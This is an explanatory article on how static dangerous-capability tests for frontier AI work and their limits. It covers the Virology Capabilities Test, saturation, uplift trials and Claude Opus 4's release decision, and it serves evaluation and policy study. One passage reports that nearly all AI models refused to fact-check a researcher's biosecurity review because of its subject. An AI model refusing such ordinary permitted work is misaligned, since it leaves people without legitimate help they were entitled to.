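# Static dangerous-capability tests for frontier AI models and what they miss about real misuse

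## What static dangerous-capability tests are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The knowledge that makes it useful to a virologist or a network engineer could also help someone who wants to spread a disease or break into a hospital's computers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. They publish the results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's risks and safeguards. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

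Many of the tests are static, meaning that the developer gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers by a fixed rule. Neither the set nor the rule changes in response to what the model does or what safeguards surround it. A written school exam is static in this sense, unlike an oral exam in which the examiner follows up a weak answer with a harder question. A benchmark is a static test that many people reuse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that researchers traditionally hold back a set of examples and reuse it so that results stay comparable.

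### The parts of a test

A test's questions or tasks, called items, vary widely. LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions, including some on interpreting figures. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of laboratory scenarios that PhD-level virologists wrote. In cybersecurity, an item is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve something hidden there. The exercise may take many steps, but it is still static as long as the target and the condition for success stay the same.

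Scoring depends on the type of item. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, describes three procedures. If a question has one right answer, a program compares the model's answer with the key. For long written answers, an expert grades the response against a rubric that states what it must contain to earn each mark. Another AI model can do this grading, but NIST warns that this can introduce further error. For computer tasks, the scorer checks whether the model achieved the required result.

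Automatic scoring also affects which items people choose to write. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs that works on shared methods, cautions in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers who automate tend to measure what a machine can score easily rather than what they wanted to measure. It recommends checking an automatic grader against human judgement on a sample of answers.

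A score means little without a comparison group. Ten per cent could be a poor result or a remarkable one, depending on how hard the questions are, so evaluators usually have people attempt the same questions. Comparing the model with specialists shows whether it matches them on those questions, while comparing it with novices who have internet access shows whether it does better than a layperson can by looking things up in the time allowed. A model can easily beat the novices and still lose to the specialists.

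The last part is the system being tested, which a model's name doesn't fully identify. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), NTI's overview of a project with evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists what a report should specify besides the underlying model: the developer's standing instructions to the model, the settings, the tools, the software that connects the model to the tools, and the safeguards. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the underlying model stays the same. NTI gives the example of reasoning effort, which is how much working-out a model does before it answers. A tester who sets it to "high" instead of "max" may get a different score, and reports don't always give the setting.

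### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Suppose a bicycle shop wants to put a chatbot on its website. The shop first runs a capability test to find out what the underlying model can do, by asking it fifty questions about repairing brakes and counting the correct answers. But the shop's insurer does not want the chatbot to give advice on brakes, so the shop adds an instruction to decline such questions and a filter to block any answers the model gives anyway. The shop then runs a safeguard test by sending the chatbot fifty messages from imaginary customers with brake trouble and counting the refusals.

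If the chatbot declines all fifty messages, the shop has learned that its instruction and filter work on those messages, but nothing about how well the model understands brakes. Without the filter, the same model might give perfect instructions or complete nonsense. Similarly, a model that fails the repair questions knows little about repairs, but the filter may still be useless, in which case the chatbot will give bad advice to every customer who asks.

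According to NTI, a safeguard test provides evidence about the controls in the configuration tested, but not about whether the underlying model lacks the dangerous capability. Low capability scores are also not evidence that a safeguard works. The distinction matters because a safeguard can fail or disappear while the model keeps the capability.

Developers therefore usually run capability tests with the safeguards reduced or absent. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places the capability test before the developer adds guardrails and the safeguard test after. If the safeguards stayed on during a capability test, a refusal and a wrong answer would both score zero, and the tester could not tell whether the model would not answer or could not. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance,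 which is known as elicitation. They may rewrite the instructions, supply tools, allow several attempts or train the model further on the kind of task in question.

### What a model adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. A model can have a dangerous capability but add little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) bases its framework for judging models that anyone can download on this idea. An analyst using the framework first describes the existing risk and defences, then looks for evidence that the model makes things worse.

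A model's uplift is the improvement in what people can do with it. In the simplest case, this is the difference between two success rates. If 30 out of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 36 out of 100 complete it with the internet and the model, the uplift is six percentage points, whatever the model scores on a written test about the same task. Researchers measure uplift with a controlled trial, in which one group has the model and a similar group does not. The Frontier Model Forum treats the difference between the groups as an indication of marginal risk.

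Estimates of a model's marginal risk depend on the baseline. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, OpenAI measures a model's help with biological and chemical threats against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Another analyst might compare a new model with rival chatbots already on the market. With the 2021 baseline, the new model's contribution includes everything those chatbots can also do, so it may shrink to almost nothing when the model is compared with them instead. Both baselines are defensible, but people who use different ones can disagree about marginal risk even when they agree on every test result.

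A model can also add marginal risk without giving anyone a new ability. NIST advises assessors to consider whether a model lets people cause an existing kind of harm more often, more cheaply or on a larger scale. A criminal who can already commit a crime once may gain a great deal from being able to commit it a thousand times.

### From a score to harm

Between a test result and an injured person there is a chain with four links:

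| Link | What has to be true | How someone could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model does well on the items | A static test |
| Help to a user | A person gets something useful from the model that other sources would not have given | A study of people who work with and without the model |
| Completed task | With that help, the person finishes something they would otherwise have failed to finish | A trial that checks the finished work, such as a laboratory result |
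| Harm | The completed task, together with everything else it requires, injures people or does damage | Records of real events |

A static test gives direct evidence of the score. Anything a developer concludes about the later links is an inference, and each step of that inference needs its own argument.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that if a model answers 60 per cent of the questions on a standard cybersecurity test, a tester can predict a similar result on further questions from the same set. To infer how much the model would help with real tasks, which do not come from that set, the tester has to assume that the questions are a good proxy, meaning that performance on them tracks performance on the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that static benchmarks examine a model in isolation,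 whereas misuse involves a person and a model together. A user may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. A skilled user may also get more out of a model than any of the test questions call for.

Whether a model's help leads to a completed task, and then to harm, also depends on things outside the model. NIST says that harm to public safety often arises from a chain of tasks, only some of which benefit from a model, and that it may also require equipment, a means of distribution or complicated physical work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a ladder up to a gate, the point at which a certain harm becomes feasible for a certain actor. The actor already has some rungs, such as money, training or a laboratory, and a model can supply some of the missing ones but not others. The same model may therefore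 make no practical difference to a novice who still lacks ten rungs, but a large difference to a team that lacked only one.

Interpreting a score as evidence of risk requires a threat model, an explicit account of who might do what and by which route. NTI observes that a high score on a knowledge test may provide little evidence of added risk if people are held back by a lack of materials or hands-on skill. Evidence that a model can troubleshoot failed experiments could matter more if those failures are what stop them. NTI also says that no evaluation of this kind, including uplift studies, directly measures biological risk.

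Cybersecurity tests fit this description slightly less well. A capture-the-flag exercise takes place on a computer, as a real intrusion does, and the model may complete it from start to finish without a human user. But both the task and the target are made for practice, so testers must still infer how far success would carry over to a defended network in daily use. The gap is wider in biology, where the test items are text and the real task is manual work.

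### Thresholds and release decisions

Developers turn test results into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or limits on release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of the twelve developers with published policies used them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the structure as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer must take certain measures if a model crosses a certain line.

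OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help towards creating a known threat to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well. An internal group of safety leaders reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold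 for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing.

Such a threshold describes what people could achieve, whereas a static test produces a number, so somebody has to decide which number corresponds to the threshold. METR noted that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies, while Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. The thresholds also differ in whom they describe. In Zhang's survey of the twelve policies, Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert" in the section on weapons of mass destruction and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors", while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe the people they have in mind. The same score could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's.

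Static tests are usually run early in an evaluation. NIST suggests that developers begin with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests, which may indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and move to more expensive and precise measurements if the results are unclear or worrying. According to NTI, testers can rule out a threshold, meaning conclude from poor results that the model has not reached it, only if the test was sensitive to the capability and they elicited the model's performance adequately.

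A fixed test is an appealing place to start because, once the items are written, a developer can run them on every new model for little more than the cost of computing, without recruiting volunteers or booking a laboratory. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot meet every objective. Because the items and scoring stay the same, another team can repeat the test, and a developer can compare this year's model with last year's or a competitor's. These comparisons stop working when the test reaches saturation, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them or signals new risk.

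Testing also has to be fast. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that testing had to keep pace. The company built a growing suite of automated tests to keep up, and kept slower "deep dives" by experts to check that those tests were measuring the right things.

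### Adaptive and large-scale misuse

A test with a fixed list of questions represents one kind of interaction with a model, in which the model answers a question and the answer is scored. Real misuse can take other forms.

Adaptive misuse is misuse by people who change their approach in response to what the model or its safeguards do. They may rephrase a request the model refuses, or respond to a poor answer by asking a follow-up question or by taking the problem to another tool and coming back. Developers try to imitate this with red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and adjust as they go. Open-ended red-teaming is by definition not a static test. Zhang considers automated tests reproducible and broad, but limited in how well they can model a back-and-forth process.

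Large-scale misuse causes harm through many requests, accounts, targets or automated runs, rather than through any single answer. Plenty of people can write a fraudulent letter unaided, so a model that writes one adds almost nothing. It adds much more by writing a hundred thousand, each fitted to its recipient, even though no single letter would score higher than the first. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers this kind of change, since a model can reach it by removing the bottlenecks that keep cyber operations small. A campaign can also be both adaptive and large if whoever runs it checks which of the first thousand attempts failed and changes the next thousand accordingly.

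## The Virology Capabilities Test and what a benchmark score means

The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is a static test of how well a model can help virologists whose experiments have gone wrong. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. By June, it was among the three public benchmarks AI developers used most often to test for biological risk. The best models now score almost three times as high as expert virologists, but it is hard to tell how dangerous that makes them.

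### Building the test

Much laboratory work consists of finding out why a procedure failed, often from an ambiguous image, and deciding what to change. Researchers learn this from colleagues and their own mistakes, and little of it gets into textbooks. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exams on academic facts miss this tacit knowledge, so the organisation set out to write questions that depend on it.

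SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience; they averaged almost six years. Of these, 68 contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number as 57.) Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind. Non-experts then tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

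The web-search check makes the VCT more relevant to marginal risk than a quiz would be. SecureBio also deliberately chose questions about virology methods that could be misused, and about closely related methods. It left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Laboratories use all the methods in the test every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio says the VCT does not measure hazard as such.

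### Scoring

In the format that SecureBio recommends, called multiple-response, the model sees several statements and has to select all the correct ones. An invented question about baking shows how this works:

*A baker's loaf has come out flat and dense. The yeast foamed normally in warm water, but the kitchen was at 15°C instead of the usual 24°C, and the baker put the dough in the oven after one hour, as always. Which statements are correct?*

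- A. The dough needed more time to rise.
- B. The yeast was dead.
- C. A warmer spot would have helped.
- D. More salt would have made the dough rise faster.
- E. A second hour of rising would have made the loaf denser.

The correct answer is A and C. Someone who selects only A gets no marks, and neither does someone who selects A, C and D. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the tests that the company ran on its own model, writes the rule as a formula:

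Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The term 1[…] equals one if the two sets are identical and zero otherwise.

This rule makes guessing almost useless. On an ordinary question with four choices and one right answer, a guesser succeeds 25 per cent of the time. In the baking question, each of the five statements can be included or left out, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible answers. Only one is right, so a guess succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. VCT questions have between four and ten statements, and with ten the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

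All-or-nothing scoring also makes people who know a good deal look ignorant, and it turns a moderate difference in knowledge into a much larger one in score. If every question had five statements and mistakes on them were independent, someone who judged 74 per cent of the statements correctly would get all five right on only 22 per cent of the questions. Someone who judged 91 per cent correctly would score about 62 per cent.

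### Experts and models

Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on the VCT. They could use the internet, and SecureBio gave each of them questions from the areas in which they had said they were most competent. A chart in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the expert baseline at 21.6 per cent, with no explanation. SecureBio revised the question set in July 2026, which might account for the change, but half a percentage point doesn't affect any comparison with current models.

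Experts may have scored so low partly because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem. In SecureBio's interpretation, individual experts were worse than expected at identifying this consensus, while models are good at it because they have learned from the writing of a great many specialists. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with the experts behind the key. Those experts will usually be right, but SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, so the highest meaningful score may be somewhat below 100 per cent. SecureBio also began to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

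The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out. When SecureBio published the VCT, the leader was OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions that each of them had answered. Scores have kept rising since:

| Who or what answered | Date | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
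| Expert virologists | Published April 2025 | Subsets in their own areas | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | All 322 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published April 2025 | All 322 | 37.6% |
| o3 | Published April 2025 | All 322 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tested April 2026 | All 322 | 52.0% |
| Beam | Published November 2026 | 107 text-only questions, revised set | 52% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested before release in November 2026 | Original and revised sets | About 61% on each |

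GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, and according to SecureBio it was the second model to do so, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The percentage of experts outscored therefore reached its maximum in spring 2026 and can't register further improvement. Accuracy can still rise, but the latest gain was small, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring roughly three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

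The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. SecureBio designed the revised 279-question set, VCT-v2, to be harder to solve through shortcuts, meaning clues that let a model find the answer without knowing the virology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result. Reflection AI used only the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1 per cent.

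A model's score also depends on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right. Its score is 7 per cent if refusals count as wrong answers and 70 per cent if the tester leaves them out. Reflection AI counts them as wrong on this test, whereas the 61 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra is "refusal-corrected", which means that SecureBio left them out. That 61 per cent also comes from a variant that ran without OpenAI's biological filters, so it reflects what the underlying model knows rather than the help an ordinary customer would get.

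The underlying capability matters more for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take the model back or watch how people use it. Reflection AI tested Beam, one of these open-weight models, alongside twelve others. The best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent on the text-only questions, so open-weight models can also score well above the expert baseline.

### WMDP and LAB-Bench

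The VCT replaced easier tests, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), as the most informative public measure. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 1,273 questions in biology alone. Researchers designed it partly for work on unlearning, which means training a model to lose certain knowledge while keeping the rest. A large set of factual questions lets them check quickly whether the knowledge is gone, but it reveals little about how much practical help a model can give. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 per cent on WMDP, against 60 per cent for experts.

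LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to real work, with questions on handling DNA sequences and designing protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments). FutureHouse made it to find out whether models could be useful research assistants, so it does not concentrate on dangerous methods. For the part called ProtocolQA, FutureHouse inserted errors into published protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. They also point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

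Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about real risk than either of the others, mainly because it focuses on tacit knowledge. But Bryce Cai, who works on biology tests at SecureBio, notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the VCT covers only single-turn conversations, so it doesn't measure how well a model helps someone who tries the advice, fails again and comes back.

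### Epoch AI's review

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Ho and Berg examined what eight developers had published about their tests for biological risk. They were responding to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold.

Ho and Berg counted as benchmarks only question sets with definite answers that a program can grade. By that definition, benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The total number of tests also differed, with Anthropic reporting ten for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI only four for o3 and o4-mini. Meta had published a less thorough set of tests. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had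 tested for biological risk.

WMDP, LAB-Bench and most other public multiple-choice tests were largely saturated by then. Models had mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023, but two years later they scored clearly above the experts and close to full marks. Of the three most widely used benchmarks, only the VCT could still distinguish between strong models.

Ho and Berg criticized the tests that were not public benchmarks for a different reason. Outsiders could hardly tell what these tests measured, because developers often left out the grading rubric, the range of possible scores, the effort put into elicitation and the identity of the red-teamers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric for a weapons task could help someone carry it out. But publishing the range of possible scores would not help anyone build a weapon, and Ho and Berg concluded that fear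 of leaking dangerous information could not be the whole explanation. They noted that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because an alarming result brings costs and delays.

Private tests also made it hard to compare companies, because when each developer runs its own test on its own model, nobody can tell whether a reassuring result reflects a safer model or an easier test. SecureBio has since reduced this problem for its own benchmarks with a public dashboard. It covers models from nine companies over more than three years, all run with identical configurations.

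### Low scores and high scores

According to Ho and Berg, a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds minimal biological risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous. Answering the questions is much easier than doing the task they stand for, so a model that can't troubleshoot an experiment on paper is unlikely to guide a beginner through a real one, while one that can may still be of little use to the beginner.

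Failing a test can be stronger evidence about a model than passing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, meaning that they could help a novice do serious harm, and that 19 of these 20 pass a certain test. Of the 80 harmless models, 48 also pass, because the test is easier than the real task. A tester can be fairly confident that a model that fails is harmless, since only one of the 33 that fail is dangerous, or 3 per cent. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, because 19 of the 67 models that pass are dangerous, or 28 per cent, which is not far above the 20 per cent among all 100 models.

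Saturation makes this worse. If 76 of the 80 harmless models also pass, then 19 of the 95 models that pass are dangerous. That is 20 per cent, the same share as among all the models tested, so the tester learns nothing from a pass about whether a model is dangerous.

A low score is reassuring only if dangerous models would do well on the test. Suppose the testers make little effort at elicitation, so that six of the 20 dangerous models fail instead of one. If 32 harmless models fail too, as before, six of the 38 models that fail are dangerous, or 16 per cent. A failure is then hardly more reassuring than no test at all. In FutureHouse's early results from 2024, for example, models performed far below PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting protocols, but the researchers could use tools such as web search and the models could not.

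A developer can also lower a model's score without removing the danger. Unlearning methods have reduced models' scores on WMDP while largely preserving their general abilities, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this doesn't show that the hazardous capability is completely or permanently gone. The questions only sample the knowledge that the researchers wanted to remove. A low score from a model trained to do badly on such questions is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks that knowledge than the same score from a model without this training.

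Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons stress that, however high a model scores, building a weapon also takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests barely measure either, but they doubt that these objections settle the question, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, some tacit knowledge can be put into words, and quite a few people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests provided no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that nobody could rule it out, and that Anthropic's precautions were therefore largely justified.

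A small experiment by Reflection AI shows that a model can score high on the VCT and still give novices little actual help. Twenty people without a scientific education each spent five hours writing a plan for making a dangerous virus, ten with an early version of Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Both models beat the experts on the text-only VCT questions by about 30 percentage points, but when an expert graded the plans against a rubric, 17 of the 20 participants scored zero.

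However, one of the people with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's combined total. The average user got almost nothing out of either model, but a threat of this kind depends on the exceptions. Twenty people are too few to show how common those are. The experiment also had no group without a model, so it can't show whether Kimi K3 was responsible for the successful participant's result. Nobody tested whether the plan would work in a laboratory.

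Reflection AI relied partly on this experiment when it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam's VCT score did not rule out that rating, because several models already available for download scored at least as high.

### The case for harder tests

If only low scores are informative, developers will run out of informative results as models improve. Righetti (2024) anticipated this problem in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. He imagines an AI company whose model excels at biology exams. Sceptics say the exams only test facts that anyone can look up, so the company commissions questions that a search engine can't answer. When the model passes those, the sceptics point out that it may still be unable to fix a failed experiment.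 If the model learns to do that too, they can object that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask.

Righetti is worried because each of these objections is reasonable. Locking down a model or pausing its development is expensive for a company and deprives other people of the model's benefits, so decision-makers will want convincing evidence before doing either. If low scores can reassure them but high scores can't convince them of danger, a dangerous model may one day score high on every test without anyone acting. Righetti thought that models might match experts on all existing tests as early as 2025 or 2026. Eight months after that prediction, the VCT showed that models had already matched experts in virology troubleshooting.

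Righetti proposes starting from the result that would change people's minds and designing a test that could produce it. In his hypothetical gold standard, a large group of non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage, and has to find the protocols, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills alone. He concedes that the design leaves questions open, such as whether a success rate of 5 per cent would be alarming enough or whether it would have to be 50. The trial would also be far slower and more expensive than any question set. Active Site, a research organisation, has since run a smaller laboratory trial with novices.

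Most of the new tests are more modest. SecureBio has written three more sets of questions: one on laboratory work with especially worrying human pathogens, one on everyday molecular biology, and one on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. These tests still have the old problem. On the pathogen test, all thirteen open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48 and 61 per cent, while experts' median score on questions from their own areas was below 31 per cent.

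OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports that the company still used an open-ended version of ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test in October 2026. The next month, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains the change by noting that tests built around figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results, since researchers publish their clearest images.

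Older tests may still contain useful questions even when their total scores no longer mean much. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. This statistical method estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a harder group still distinguished between models. Recent progress was concentrated in that harder group, which is in theory more relevant to real-world risk. A benchmark's average score can therefore barely change while models improve on the harder tasks.

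Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed several hundred papers to examine the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk. The review covered benchmarks, uplift trials, unlearning research, companies' safety policies and checks by firms that sell DNA. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a short account of the project, Turner says he tried to have AI models fact-check the manuscript and nearly all of them refused because of the subject. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that a capability score may reflect little of what a user gets from a model with its safeguards on.

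A model can also do well on one kind of biological task and badly on another. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Turner describes an exercise in which OpenAI gave two experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They played an adversary with no specialist knowledge looking for dangerous ideas, and used short, open-ended requests. The experts judged the model weak at this because it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new. Their verdict is consistent with SecureBio's 61 per cent result for the same model, because the VCT supplies the problem and asks only for the solution.

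## Claude Opus 4 and the release decisions of 2025

Until May 2025, developers had mostly used dangerous-capability tests to rule out serious risk. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards against biological misuse that it wasn't sure the model needed. Its tests had not shown that the model was dangerous, but they could no longer rule that out. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later.

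### Ruling risk out in 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking rubrics, and its experts graded the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

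The tasks and rubrics were fixed, as in a static test, but the participants could talk to the model however they liked. The biologists also got a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced differences of this size. But the study could also have missed a real effect, because each comparison had only about 25 people per group. If scores typically varied by two points from person to person (an invented figure), a difference would have to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant. With 100 people per group, that threshold would fall to about 0.6, and an improvement of 0.88 would be significant. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects.

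A developer also has to decide how large an effect would be worrying before testing for significance. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning, and more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again not significantly more. Other features of the study may have made the model seem less useful than it was. For security reasons, GPT-4 could not browse the web or use its data-analysis tool, and everyone worked alone in a session of at most five hours, though the time limit probably mattered little, since only two people failed to finish. Answers written with GPT-4 were more complete, but this may overstate the model's usefulness, because people who work from web pages don't always write down every detail they find.

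RAND published a study on the same question that month. Small teams spent several weeks planning a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality. The researchers concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. OpenAI concluded more cautiously that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both conclusions might overstate the results. RAND, for instance, had tested only whether a model helped people write a plan.

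Neither study found a significant effect, but that does not show there was none. A developer can easily confuse the two and conclude that, if people do no better with the model than with the internet, it has not reached the threshold and can be released with ordinary safeguards. A small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 shows why a null result can be weak evidence. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, so the model had little room to help. Anthropic did not treat the trial as strong evidence either way.

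### The threshold for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In the version that applied to Claude Opus 4, each capability threshold required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Most discussion in 2025 was about the step from ASL-2, the ordinary level, to ASL-3.

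A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. It needed ASL-4 if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic compared the model's help with what people could do using the tools of 2023, so its baseline, unlike OpenAI's, includes the first popular chatbots.

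Although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon, the published evidence was almost entirely about biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 explains that the company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but the results are secret, and even Anthropic receives only general findings.

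Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Most of its tests were rule-out tests. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is much harder and usually requires a trial with people.

Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including versions without safety training, and counted the best score any of them achieved. One team wrote a report on the results and a second team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decided which safeguards each model needed.

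### Mixed results

These were the main biological tests for ASL-3 that had a fixed line:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three, far below it on interpreting figures |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Expert level or better on more than 80% | Better than experts on 52% |
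| Two long virology tasks that the model does alone | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Designing DNA that would work and also pass suppliers' screening | Success with at least one pathogen | No complete success |
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |

This table supports arguments both for and against stronger safeguards. The VCT result was above the line, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. Anthropic considered VCT saturated for its purposes. On the 33 questions about weapons, Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic didn't trust small differences because human graders' marks varied so much.

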